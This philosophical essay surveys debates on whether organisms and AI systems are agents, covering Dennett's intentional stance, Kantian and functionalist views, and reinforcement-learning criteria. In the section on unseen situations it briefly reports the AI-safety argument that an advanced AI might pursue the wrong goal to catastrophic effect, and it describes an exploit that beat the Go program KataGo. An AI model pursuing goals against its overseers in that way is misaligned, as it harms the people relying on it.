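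DiFrisco and Gawne say that a goal can explain something only if biologists can link it to something detectable other than the outcome of the behaviour. Ball calls this a good point, but answers that a fox is trying to catch a hare whether or not it succeeds, and that the brain circuits governing the chase are detectable. He extends this to a "phage" hunting a bacterium, but the word usually means a virus that drifts until it bumps into its host. A white blood cell would be a better example, because it does chase bacteria, and biologists can study how it senses and moves without waiting to see whether it catches anything.

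Babcock and McShea's theory meets the demand differently, by placing the source of a goal in a field outside the organism. For example, researchers can measure a sugar gradient before a bacterium moves. But gravity is also a field, so the theory again allows for organisms whose goal is to stay near the ground.

Goals are easier to test for in animals with nervous systems than DiFrisco allows. He told Quanta Magazine that nobody can test whether organisms devise their own goals "unless we're dealing with cognitive subjects that can report on their own mental states". Taken strictly, this rules out human infants, as well as the primates that he and Gawne are willing to include. Psychologists have tests that don't need such reports. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then, away from the lever, made the rats associate the pellets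 with sickness. When the rats were returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, they pressed it less than rats that still liked the pellets. If the pressing had been mere habit, it would have continued as before, so the rats were apparently pressing to get the pellets. This suggests that psychological agency extends beyond primates, but it is not evidence of agency in ferns.

### Whole organisms and their parts

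Defenders of agency also say that organisms determine themselves. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh speak of living systems "participating" in their own development and upkeep. DiFrisco and Gawne say they can't tell what this means. A hospital patient can take part in her treatment or leave it to the doctors, because the treatment is separate from her. An organism's development is not, so it is hard to see how the organism could fail to take part in it.

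Calling an organism an agent might mean that the whole organism, and not just some part of it, causes what it does. DiFrisco and Gawne object that this is untestable. To find out whether one thing causes another, experimenters change the first and see what happens to the second. They can warm a yeast cell or remove one of its proteins, but they can't alter the whole cell while leaving its parts alone. Besides, biologists who investigate what looks like the behaviour of a whole organism often find that one part controls it. In mammals, for example, a small population of neurons largely controls the daily rhythm of sleeping and waking.

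Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, thinks organisms are genuine causes. He and Henry Potter object to the habit of attributing an action to a state inside the organism, such as a particular belief. If such states do all the causing, the agent itself has no causal role. Ball points out, more concretely, that one region of an insect's brain may start a turn, but it relies on the senses for information and on the muscles to carry the turn out.

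The argument about testing is weaker than it looks. Temperature is a cause, even though nobody can change the temperature of a gas without changing the motion of its molecules. In an organism, experimenters can sometimes rearrange the connections between parts while leaving the parts much as they were. If the organism's behaviour changes, its organisation makes a difference. DiFrisco and Gawne can accept this, since they agree that a cell's parts depend on one another and keep the cell going. But Potter and Mitchell also want the organism itself to count as the cause, and it is not clear which experiment would come out differently if they were right.

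In a related dispute about mechanisms, Sultan, Moczek and Walsh argue that mechanistic explanations run from the parts to the whole, and so miss how the whole and its surroundings affect the parts. DiFrisco and Gawne reply with the example of a nerve cell. Proteins called ion channels let charged particles through the cell's membrane, which changes the voltage across it, and the voltage in turn opens and closes the channels. A property of the whole cell thus controls some of its parts, and physiologists explain this without mentioning agency. When a stem cell develops differently in different tissues, biologists include the signals from the surrounding tissue in the mechanism. Ball agrees with all of this. He thinks agency has mechanisms, and admits that some writing on the subject suggests otherwise.

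Self-determination might instead mean having a choice. Internal causes are not enough for it, since the make-up of a moon's interior affects how tides heat it, and moons are not self-determining. *E. coli* has something more like a choice. It uses glucose if it can, but when glucose is scarce and lactose is available, it switches on a cluster of genes that let it digest lactose. DiFrisco and Gawne would call this "multistability", meaning that a system has more than one stable state and can move between them, and not a decision. They also point out that a layer of fluid heated from below can switch between patterns of flow, so if switching is enough for choice, the fluid has a choice too. Biologists have tested mathematical models of the lactose switch, and calling it a decision adds nothing to those models.

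The bacterium's switch is good for the bacterium, whereas the fluid gains nothing from its patterns. DiFrisco and Gawne would say that "good for" means only that selection favoured the switch. Defenders of the organisational account think the phrase can refer to how the bacterium works now.

### Agency in small amounts

The biologist Michael Levin treats agency as a matter of degree and attributes some of it to cells and tissues. In a 2020 essay that Ball quotes, Levin and the philosopher Daniel Dennett say that agents in their sense must be built so that they can use information to carry out tasks, beginning with staying alive, but need not be conscious or have minds. Treating agency as a matter of degree avoids having to find a point in evolution at which it suddenly appeared.

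DiFrisco and Gawne compare this with flight. Birds evolved flight gradually, but saying that their wingless dinosaur ancestors could fly a little only describes those ancestors in terms of the later ability, and doesn't explain how flight evolved. DiFrisco and Gawne also warn that similar reasoning leads some philosophers to panpsychism, the view that even elementary particles are slightly conscious.

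The comparison shows that a trait can evolve gradually without having been there in small amounts from the start. Other traits, such as sight, were. An animal with a patch of light-sensitive cells sees badly, but it does see, and biologists learn something about the evolution of eyes by studying such patches. Whether agency is more like flight or sight depends on how one defines agency. Bacteria have a simple form of it if it requires only adjusting one's behaviour to reach an end, but if it requires deliberation, they lack it as the wingless dinosaurs lacked flight.

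Ball complains that DiFrisco and Gawne win this argument by definition, but they could say the same about him. Stankozi, in *A Hermeneutical Back-and-Forth Between Different Approaches to Agency*, thinks that people who start from humans set the standard for agency too high and people who start from bacteria set it too low. She recommends moving between the two approaches. This would probably help researchers notice what each misses, though it would not establish whether bacteria and humans share one capacity or have two different ones.

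DiFrisco and Gawne also offer a psychological explanation for why agency in simple organisms seems so plausible. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published an experiment using a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about. Viewers usually describe one shape as chasing or bullying another. People also readily accept false statements about purposes, such as that the Earth has an ozone layer in order to protect it from ultraviolet light. In a 2020 experiment by Roberts and colleagues, even people who rejected such statements when given time to think tended to accept them when they had to answer in about three seconds.

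Ball replies that Heider and Simmel designed the movements in their film to suggest a story, so the viewers were right to detect purposes and only mistook where they came from. This reply doesn't apply to the ozone layer, which nobody designed. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that a bias towards seeing agents does not prove that bacteria aren't agents. But the bias does mean that biologists should give little weight to how natural it feels to call bacteria agents.

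### The evidence from experiments

DiFrisco and Gawne end with a challenge to show concretely what agency can do for biological research that existing explanations can't do better. Sultan told Quanta Magazine that they had misunderstood her proposal. She said that it involves nothing "spooky" and that the agency of organisms can be tested empirically.

As part of their evidence, she, Moczek and Walsh cite what genes have failed to explain. Researchers identified 115 places in the human genome associated with body mass index, but together these explained less than 3% of the variation among adults. An analysis of 700,000 people raised the figure only to 6%. In *The intellectual vacuity of attributing "agency" and "purpose" to organisms* (Why Evolution Is True, 2024), the evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne replies that 40% to 70% of this variation is genetic, judging by comparisons between relatives.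 He suspects that many of the relevant variants are too rare, or have effects too small, for the usual methods to detect. For height, he says, larger samples have almost closed the same gap. Even if the gap for body mass never closes, the unexplained variation would not be evidence of agency, because it would not favour any particular explanation.

The experiments on *Polygonum persicaria*, a common weed that Sultan studies, are much stronger evidence. *Epigenetic Changes Occurring in Plant Inbreeding* describes one that used 12 inbred lines, each made up of genetically almost identical plants. Experimenters kept some parent plants short of water and grew others in good conditions, then planted the offspring of both groups in dry soil. The offspring of the drought-stressed parents grew larger root systems. The experimenters also treated some of the offspring with zebularine, a drug that removes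 methyl groups, small chemical tags on DNA that can affect gene activity. The treatment eliminated the advantage in the offspring of drought-stressed parents and made no difference in the other offspring.

Baker, Berg and Sultan (2018) reported something similar with light in *Context-Dependent Developmental Effects of Parental Shade Versus Sun*. They grew parent plants from five inbred lines in sun or shade and found that the effect on the seedlings, again caused by methyl tags, depended on the seedlings' own conditions.

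These results support Sultan's claim that plants inherit more than a DNA sequence, but not the claim that biologists need the concept of agency to discover this. Baker and colleagues listed "transgenerational plasticity" among their keywords, but not agency. The zebularine experiment is also the kind of test that DiFrisco and Gawne recommend, in which researchers alter one property of a system and observe the effect.

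The idea of agency also doesn't predict which plants will prepare their offspring for drought. Van Dooren, Bortolini Silveira and colleagues (2020), in *Mild drought in the vegetative stage*, found that mild drought changed the growth of *Arabidopsis*, a small plant that geneticists often study, but they found no effect on later generations. If *Polygonum* prepares its offspring for drought because it is an agent, *Arabidopsis* should presumably do so too. A biologist thinking about adaptation can at least predict that such preparation should be useful where a dry season for the parents usually means a dry season for the offspring.

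Sultan, Moczek and Walsh also discuss how new traits arise. *Polypterus* is a fish with lungs that can drag itself along on its fins. When researchers raised some on land, the fish changed their gait, posture and skeletons in ways that resemble the fossils of the first land vertebrates. Tadpoles that normally eat plant and animal debris developed guts partly like those of meat-eating species when they were forced to eat meat. The three authors suggest that organisms' responses to unfamiliar conditions tend to be useful, and that evolution can then build on them.

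Why Evolution Is True presents these cases as ordinary "norms of reaction", the range of forms that one set of genes produces in different environments. Coyne notes that the ancestors of *Polypterus* may have crossed land between drying pools, and that tadpoles may often have found extra meat. He would be impressed by an organism that developed a useful response to conditions its ancestors could never have met, but he knows of none.

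That would be an interesting discovery, but explaining it might still not require agency. Bone thickens where it bears more load, whatever the source of the load. An animal could therefore adapt its skeleton to a situation that no ancestor ever faced, using a mechanism that selection favoured in more familiar situations. Fulda discusses *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism that can respond to an irritant by bending away, contracting, or letting go of its anchorage and swimming off. This is a striking case of reaching one end by several routes, but "plasticity" already describes it. Okasha complained to Quanta Magazine that agency often seems to be "no more than a fancy synonym" for plasticity, and he appears to be right about these experiments.

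Ball's best case for agency in evolution is that animals change their own circumstances. If some try a new food or move to a new habitat, their descendants face different selection pressures. Evolutionary biologists call this "behavioural drive", and Ball concludes that it is too late to keep agency out of their theory. But biologists can describe how behaviour affects selection without settling whether the animals are agents. *Autopoiesis, Thermodynamics, and the Natural Drift of Living Beings* makes a similar point against Walsh, who says that *only* a theory of agents can capture what organisms contribute to evolution. The paper offers an alternative account that gives organisms a central place without attributing goals to them.

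Defenders of agency have begun to accept that the burden of proof is on them. In a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, Ball acknowledges that nobody has a theory of agency that could support a research programme. Mitchell calls the question of what the concept adds "a really key question", and Potter thinks the next step is to develop ways of measuring different dimensions of agency. Such measures would answer DiFrisco and Gawne if, for example, they predicted better than existing measures of plasticity and learning which species cope with an unfamiliar environment.

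## Treating systems as agents because it predicts them

A biologist could accept all of DiFrisco and Gawne's objections and still say that a bacterium "wants" sugar, because that is a quick way to predict where it will swim. Philosophers call this instrumentalism about agency: talking about agents because it is useful, without claiming that the talk describes a real property. This view may appeal to anyone who finds eliminativism too strict and realism too bold. But it is hard to explain why the talk is useful if there is no such property.

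### Dennett's three stances

Starting in 1971, Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this approach. He often illustrated it with someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move.

To predict a chess computer's next move, you could take what Dennett calls the physical stance and calculate the move from the state of every circuit and the laws of physics. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. From the design stance, you ignore the circuits and work out what the program's instructions will produce. That is much easier, although you will be wrong if the computer overheats and stops running the program properly. From the intentional stance, you ignore the program too. You assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board, and you ask what a sensible player would do. If you have just left your queen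 undefended, you predict that the computer will take it.

In *Agential thinking*, Veit (2021) quotes Dennett's instructions for using the intentional stance. You treat the object as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. You assume that the object believes roughly what it ought to, rather than looking inside it to find out what it believes.

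Some people use the stance to define what an agent is. *Decomposing agency*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that we think of something as an agent if we can predict it more easily by treating it as having beliefs and desires that guide its actions. Its examples include cats and countries.

Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts its behaviour. On his view, if the stance reliably predicts the chess computer's moves, there is no further fact about whether it really wants to win or only behaves *as if* it did.

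### What makes a pattern real

If a system counts as an agent because treating it as one predicts its behaviour, agency seems to depend on who is watching. Dennett argued that beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour, which exist whether or not a particular observer needs them. He imagined Martians who know so much physics that they can predict every human movement particle by particle, without the intentional stance. When somebody orders shares by telephone, the Martians foresee both the sounds and the effect on the market. But the buyer could have sent a letter, or used different words, and the market would have reacted the same way. Martians who calculated each case separately would predict them all correctly and still miss what they had in common.

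In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett connected this idea to data compression. You can always describe a picture made of a million black or white dots by listing every dot, but if it shows stripes with a few stray dots, it is shorter to state the rule for the stripes and list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. Later researchers have built formal tests of agency on similar comparisons.

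One of his illustrations was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, somebody could arrange the cells to form a computer that plays chess. An observer who recognised the computer could predict what huge numbers of cells would do by working out which chess moves are good. Some predictions would be wrong, but the observer would avoid an enormous amount of calculation.

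Dennett accepted that two interpretations can fit a person's behaviour about equally well and still differ on what she believes. In such cases, he thought, nothing settles which interpretation is right. He still considered himself a mild realist, and the label seems fair, because he was committed to a real property of how a system behaves. He left open what machinery produces the behaviour.

### Organisms that behave as if they were agents

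Biologists who talk about agents often commit to less than Dennett did. Samir Okasha's as-if agents are an example. According to Veit, Okasha holds that treating an organism as if it were trying to maximise its fitness makes sense only if the organism has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits all contribute to one goal.

That condition can fail. Some male mice carry a stretch of chromosome called the *t* haplotype, which handicaps the sperm that lack it. These males therefore pass it to about 90% of their offspring, even though mice that inherit two copies often die before birth. It would be odd to ask what the mouse is trying to achieve by passing it on so often. Okasha also advises biologists not to treat natural selection itself as an agent, because talk of "Mother Nature" suggests that selection aims at ever fitter organisms.

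Veit defines agential thinking as modelling something as making a choice to achieve a goal. He suspects that people overrate this way of thinking because they find it so hard to stop. The neuroscientist and ventriloquist Michael Graziano brings an orangutan puppet called Kevin to his lectures, and audiences can't help feeling that Kevin is aware. Similarly, viewers of Heider and Simmel's film see one shape chasing another.

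Veit's main example of harm involves the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. When it grows in a beaker of broth, some cells mutate and produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where they get more oxygen. Further mutants, which biologists call "cheats", live in the mat without making glue. When cheats multiply, the mat collapses. In 2010 Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested that cheats could also help, because they can leave a doomed mat and start new ones. In 2014 Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues found that groups whose life cycle used cheats became fitter than those whose life cycle got rid of them. The biologist Corina Tarnita would rather call the cells "producers" and "non-producers", so that nobody assumes in advance that cheats are bad for the group.

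Her terms are probably better, but the example doesn't show that agential thinking delayed the discovery. Rainey and Kerr had the idea while calling the cells cheats themselves, in a paper titled "Cheats as first propagules". Veit also admits that the mistake may have been calling these particular cells cheats, rather than thinking in terms of agents at all.

His stronger point is that agential thinking works where biologists have already identified what selection is acting on, so it may only summarise what they know. The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner agrees that population geneticists could in principle manage without agents, but thinks some discoveries would have been much harder to understand that way. Both could be right, since a summary that helps researchers think of the next hypothesis is worth keeping even if the finished explanation leaves it out.

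### Whether scientists could do without agents

Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, separate two questions that people often run together. They ask whether scientists could replace explanations that mention agency without losing anything, and whether agency exists independently of us, as mass does. The possible answers give four positions:

| | Scientists could do without agency | Scientists could not do without agency |
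|---|---|---|
| Agency exists independently of us | Few defenders: why believe in something that explanations don't need? | "Neo-Aristotelian": Denis Walsh |
| Agency does not exist independently of us | "Neo-Fisherian": agency is shorthand, mainly for natural selection | "Kantian": Desmond and Huneman |

In their working definition, an agent is a system that has a purpose, responds to changes in its environment to achieve that purpose as fully as possible, and is itself a cause of its success. The last condition excludes the marble in the bowl, because the forces on it fully account for where it ends up. Similarly, people explain a branch breaking in a storm by the wind and perhaps the brittleness of the wood, without asking what the tree was trying to do. They do ask this about an Arctic poppy that turns to follow the sun.

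Desmond and Huneman first argue that attempts to do without agency have not yet succeeded. A physicist has proposed a limit on how fast bacteria can replicate, but this is a long way from deriving what bacteria do. The neuroscientist Karl Friston explains animal behaviour as minimising "free energy", roughly how surprising an animal's sensory input is, but he takes this goal as an axiom, so his explanation still relies on purposes.

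Natural selection is a better candidate for explaining behaviour without agency. It may not explain organisms that respond well to conditions unlike any their ancestors met, though Coyne said he had never seen one. If selection prepared an organism only for its ancestors' environment, its success in a new one looks like luck, whereas we would expect an organism with its own purposes to look for another way to achieve them. But selection may have favoured a general ability to cope with change. Desmond and Huneman leave this dispute open, so their survey shows at most that nobody has dispensed with agency yet.

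They draw on Kant to argue that nobody could. Kant imagined finding a regular hexagon drawn in the sand. Wind and waves could produce one, but the laws of nature make it no more likely than any of countless irregular figures, so we assume that somebody had a hexagon in mind. Similarly, an eye can see only if its many parts fit together, and the laws of mechanics don't make that arrangement more likely than others. Biologists make sense of it by thinking of the parts as being for sight.

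According to Kant, any reasoner who, like us, has to work from general laws to particular cases must think about organisms in this way. Desmond and Huneman add that even a reasoner with the computing power of the largest supercomputer would have to do so. This requirement comes from how we reason, so it is not evidence that purposes exist in nature.

Kant also wrote that nobody could explain even a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone. Veit replies that Darwin did. A Kantian could answer that biologists still need the idea of sight to recognise an eye as a single thing worth explaining. That is plausible, but biologists could need the idea of a purpose to identify what to explain without needing it in the explanation.

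The poppy and the branch raise a further difficulty. If we have to see agency in one and not the other, they must differ in some way that doesn't depend on us, and "agency" could simply be the name for that difference. Desmond and Huneman resist this step, arguing that if agency is only a matter of what an organism would have done had its purpose been different, it is unclear what anyone gains by calling it real. Dennett would have said that such a pattern is enough to make agency real.

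### Whether agency is a natural kind

SJ Beard, who works on existential risk, approaches the question from AI safety. In *Agency is not a natural kind*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Beard argues that the concept of agency is very useful but does not pick out a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is divided and not only the interests of those who classify. Beard expects a natural kind to have a clear boundary, or to depend on a clear property that comes in degrees, and thinks that agency does neither.

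Beard compares agency with Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit argued that being the same person over time consists in other facts, mainly how memories, intentions and character carry over. He imagined surgeons replacing more and more of his brain and body with somebody else's. He would survive if they replaced very little, but not if they replaced everything. In the cases between, once you know what the surgeons replaced and which memories remain, there is nothing more to discover about whether the result is still Parfit. Likewise, on Beard's view, someone who asks about a system's agency wants to know how it makes decisions and acts on them. Calling the system an agent summarises those facts well for a human being, but could mislead for an AI.

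One commenter replied that the argument might rule out too many concepts, because it didn't say what a natural kind has to be. The commenter followed Quine in assuming that a concept only has to be useful within science, and by that standard agency may qualify as well as other biological concepts do. A stricter standard would exclude many respectable concepts, including species. Species often lack clear boundaries, since some of them interbreed and bacteria exchange genes, but biologists still use the concept. Beard largely accepts this, saying that a concept isn't worse for not being a natural kind, and that "natural kind" probably isn't a natural kind either.

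The comparison with Parfit also doesn't support eliminativism. Parfit thought that people exist and that their existence consists in more basic facts. If agency is similar, agents exist, and scientists will learn most about them by studying the capacities that make up their agency.

Beard's practical concern is that people who treat agency as a natural kind also imagine an ideal form of it, in which the agent consistently maximises utility, and then assume that AI systems will approach it. Commenters pointed out that this ideal is a theory of rationality, which someone can reject without rejecting the concept of agency. Beard also tells a story about the physicist Leo Szilard, who supposedly told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. The advice made the workers more careful but did not change the uranium, whereas descriptions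 of AI systems as goal-directed can end up in their training text and might help make them goal-directed.

### Thermostats and falling stones

If something were an agent whenever it was useful to think of it as one, uranium would be an agent. Dennett's test requires successful prediction, but a stone seems to pass even that test. Someone who assumes that the stone wants to reach the ground will correctly predict that it falls when released.

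Dennett answered a similar objection with the example of a lectern. You could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that standing still is the best way to do so, but this only predicts that it will stand still, which you already knew. Attributing a desire to a falling stone doesn't help either, because the law of falling bodies is just as simple and also gives the stone's speed. The intentional stance therefore has to predict better than the alternatives, which rules out stones and marbles. This requirement also rules out hurricanes, because attributing desires to a storm doesn't help forecasters predict it.

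A thermostat is a more borderline case. Dennett was willing to credit it with a few simple beliefs and desires, but he pointed out how little they amount to. The same control mechanism, connected to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank, so nothing in the mechanism itself makes its states about temperature. Such reinterpretation gets harder as a system gains more ways of sensing and acting. Dennett therefore placed thermostats and people on a single scale and saw no need for a sharp line between them. This is a reasonable reply, provided one doesn't expect to learn much about the simplest systems by calling them agents.

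Comparing stances creates another problem if a system is an agent only while we lack a better way to predict it. Biochemists know a good deal about the proteins that control when *E. coli* tumbles, and may one day predict its path better from those proteins than from its "desire" for sugar. *E. coli* would then stop being an agent, although nothing about the bacterium had changed. Dennett could reply that the pattern is still there for anyone who looks, as it is for the Martians, but that would make agency a fact about the bacterium, which an instrumentalist wanted to avoid.

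Successful prediction can also lead us to attribute agency to the wrong thing. Treating Kevin the puppet as an agent predicts its behaviour quite well throughout a lecture, but only because Graziano is operating it.

### Situations that nobody has seen

A more serious objection is that people learn the intentional stance works for a system by watching its past behaviour, and these observations do not explain why the stance should keep working when conditions change.

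AI safety researchers have pressed this point because they worry about behaviour that nobody has yet observed. A common argument is that an advanced AI system might cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goal in new circumstances. If "it pursues a goal" means only that the intentional stance has predicted the system's behaviour so far, the argument gives no reason to trust the stance's prediction of a catastrophe.

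Mayflies that lay their eggs on cars show how such predictions fail. The assumption that a mayfly wants to lay its eggs in water would have predicted its behaviour correctly for millions of years, but it fails when there are shiny cars nearby. Mayflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, and glossy paint reflects light in a similar way, so a biologist who knew the mechanism could have foreseen the mistake. Predictions about game-playing programs can fail in the same way. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, repeatedly beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than the best professionals, by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. A competent human opponent would have seen the danger, and assuming that KataGo would see it too had worked very well until then.

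Every prediction about new cases goes beyond the evidence, even in physics, as an instrumentalist might point out. But here, the descriptions "the mayfly wants water" and "the mayfly responds to polarised light" fit its past behaviour equally well and lead to different predictions about what it will do next. Choosing between them requires evidence about what is going on inside the insect, or experiments for which they predict different results.

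A better reply is to keep Dennett's definition but add that an agent's behaviour must also be predictable from the stance in new conditions. Facts about the system's mechanism then explain why those predictions would succeed. For example, a chess program can handle positions that nobody has played because it searches through possible continuations. Dennett left room for this, since he treated what makes the stance succeed as a separate question. But calling something an agent is then a claim about what it would do in untested conditions, and only something about the system itself could make that claim true.

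### A fourth option, or one of the other three

People who talk about agents purely for convenience are close to eliminativists. DiFrisco and Gawne want to remove agency from biological explanations, and anyone who sees agency as shorthand for selection and mechanisms agrees that a complete explanation would leave it out. The two sides disagree only about whether the shorthand does more good than harm, which biologists can settle case by case.

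Dennett is closer to functional equivalence. He thought the patterns are real and that it doesn't matter what a system consists of, or whether it maintains itself. A language model that reliably works towards finishing its tasks would therefore count as an agent. But he required only the right behaviour, whereas functional equivalence also requires the right organisation behind it. The objection about new situations is a good reason to move to the stricter view, because a system's inner organisation is what would make predictions about it hold in untested conditions.

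Only the Kantian view is clearly a fourth option. Desmond and Huneman disagree with eliminativists about whether scientists could drop agency, and with the other two views about whether agency exists independently of us. But their position depends on Kant's claim that no reasoner like us could ever understand organisms without purposes, and past failures to do so don't establish that. If the claim is false, agency is a convenient shorthand that biologists could one day stop using.

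## Agency as a set of functions that different materials could carry out

Most defenders of functional equivalence hold that if two systems have the same relevant causal organisation, then either both are agents or neither is, whatever they are made of. Systems *A* and *B* have the same organisation if you can pair each relevant state of *A* with a state of *B* so that whenever an input takes *A* from one state to another and produces some output, the same input takes *B* between the paired states and produces the same output.

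### Three strengths of equivalence

Two programs that never lose at noughts and crosses could make the same moves in every game but choose them differently. One looks up its reply in a table that covers every position it can face. The other works through the possible continuations before each move and picks a move that can't lose. To make them play a version in which three in a row loses, a programmer would only have to change the line that defines a win in the searching program, but she would have to rewrite the table's replies in the other. The programs are equivalent in behaviour but not in causal roles, because only the searching program has a part that specifies the aim and other parts that use it to choose moves.

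A third kind of equivalence concerns history. In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of 304 matchboxes. Each box stood for a position and held beads whose colours stood for moves. Michie drew a bead at random from the box for the current position and made that move. After a win he added beads of the colours he had drawn, and after a loss he took some away, so the boxes gradually came to play well. If somebody who had worked out the game on paper filled a second set of boxes with the same beads, the two sets would match in behaviour and causal roles, but only Michie's would have learned by playing.

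In *Interrogating artificial agency*, Wong compares researchers who judge agency by behaviour to field biologists meeting a new species, and researchers who look for the right mechanism to physiologists. He adds that some biologists count a structure's causal history as part of the structure, and on that view an exact copy might not have the same function.

### From feedback to lists of conditions

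The modern form of the idea began with feedback. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. They called behaviour purposeful if it is directed towards a final condition in which the system reaches a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has such a final condition, unlike a clock. They called purposeful behaviour "teleological" only if feedback controls it, meaning that signals from the goal correct the system's course along the way.

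They used the same categories for animals. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs to where the mouse is about to be, which takes prediction as well as feedback. They also compared patients with damage to the cerebellum to badly adjusted machines. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings too far one way and then too far the other, as a machine's arm does when its feedback overcorrects.

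The philosopher Israel Scheffler later pointed out that a cat can wait at a hole with no mouse in it. No signals can come from a mouse that isn't there, so the cat's goal can't consist in its relation to the mouse. An obvious solution is to locate the goal inside the cat, as a state that represents what the cat is seeking, but then an observer can no longer identify the goal from behaviour alone.

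In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed three conditions for agency. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) summarise them in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*: an agent responds to its environment (interactivity), acts without constant outside direction (autonomy), and changes its behaviour through experience (adaptability). Floridi and Sanders thought that whether a system meets these conditions depends on how much detail an observer considers. One of their examples was Michie's matchboxes. Someone who watches only the games sees a player that adapts, while someone who also knows the rule for adding and removing beads sees a system following one fixed rule throughout.

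But knowing the rule shouldn't make the learning disappear. If neuroscientists discovered the rules by which connections between brain cells change, people would still learn from experience.

### Learning from consequences

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) adds a condition about how a system learned its behaviour. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an agent must have learned to respond to some feature of its surroundings because an internal state indicates that feature. For example, a bird that likes the taste of red pellets learns to peck when its visual system signals that one is there. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, also meets Dretske's condition. It learned to answer "panda" when an internal pattern indicates a panda, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

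According to Butlin, AlexNet is not an agent because it never learned from the consequences of its outputs. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the program receives the correct answer for each picture and its own answer has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. DQN, which was trained to play Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score, had to learn to make moves that earned nothing immediately but made a high score possible later.

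DQN's method, Q-learning, uses an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action, the program moves this estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the reward it has just received, *γ* is a number that discounts later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation.

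Suppose that a program can either end a game immediately for 1 point, or make a preparatory move that earns nothing but lets it score 10 points on its next move. All its estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and each update corrects half the error. The first time the program takes the longer route, its estimate for the scoring move rises to 5, while its estimate for the preparatory move stays at zero. The second time, the error for the preparatory move is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. This is already more than the 1 point for ending the game immediately, so the program will now tend to choose the preparatory move for the sake of what comes after it.

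On Butlin's account, an agent is anything that has learned to produce outputs selectively through a process sensitive to this kind of instrumental value. A heart has a function but no goal, because no such process shaped it. A program that plans using a model its programmer supplied isn't an agent either, because it has learned nothing. A reinforcement learner remains an agent after engineers stop its training, because its earlier learning still explains what it does.

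Less appealingly, this account also denies agency to some systems that behave like agents. Engineers can use supervised learning to train another network to copy DQN's moves. Butlin says that the copy is not an agent, because its training took no account of where the moves lead. He also accepts that if a perfect replica of a human being formed by chance in a swamp, it would not be an agent at first. That claim about the replica is as hard to believe as the claim that a bacterium assembled from scratch would have no goals. Engineers often train small language models to imitate large ones, and it seems odd to deny agency to the imitator if it does the same tasks and recovers from the same setbacks.

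Butlin insists on history partly because AlexNet and DQN are otherwise hard to tell apart, as neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. But DQN contains estimates of how much reward each move will lead to, and AlexNet contains nothing similar. This difference in their current causal roles could distinguish them without appeal to their past.

Other functionalists do define agency by what a system can do now. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model what would happen if the system acted in different ways as the essential property. DQN probably fails this test, since it learns how good a move is without learning what the move will lead to. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) thinks that simpler reinforcement learners are already minimal agents, and that those that use a model to look ahead can reasonably be said to act for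 reasons.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung disagrees about reasons. He thinks that acting for a reason typically also takes beliefs and an ability to reflect on the reason and endorse or reject it. He calls this intentionality, and it is the most demanding of his five dimensions of agency. The others are goal-directedness, which he understands much as Dennett does; autonomy (acting unprompted and relying on learning); efficacy (affecting the world without somebody else's help); and planning. A system with no goal-directedness is not an agent at all. A pocket calculator has none, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out.

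Dung does not combine the dimensions into a total. One system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Many pairs of systems therefore can't be ranked overall. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome who can communicate only with her eyes has less efficacy than a mouse but far more intentionality.

### What the lists imply for the four cases

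Neither Butlin nor Dung discusses all four of the standard examples, but their conditions suggest the following verdicts.

| | Thermostat | Hurricane | Bacterium | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow: feedback towards a goal | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, when results correct its next command |
| Floridi and Sanders | No: experience doesn't change its behaviour | No: the same reason | Yes, if adjusting its senses counts as adapting | Yes, if adapting within a task is enough |
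| Butlin | No: it has not learned | No: it has not learned | Probably not: its swimming comes from selection | Depends on its training |
| Dung | Barely: it holds a temperature steady | No: it has no goals | Low: no planning or intentionality | Mixed: it can plan, but waits for a task |

*E. coli* is a borderline case for adaptability because it adjusts the sensitivity of its receptors to the surrounding sugar level, which is a very limited way of learning from experience. Butlin leaves living things for later work, but he says it would count in favour of his account if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not.

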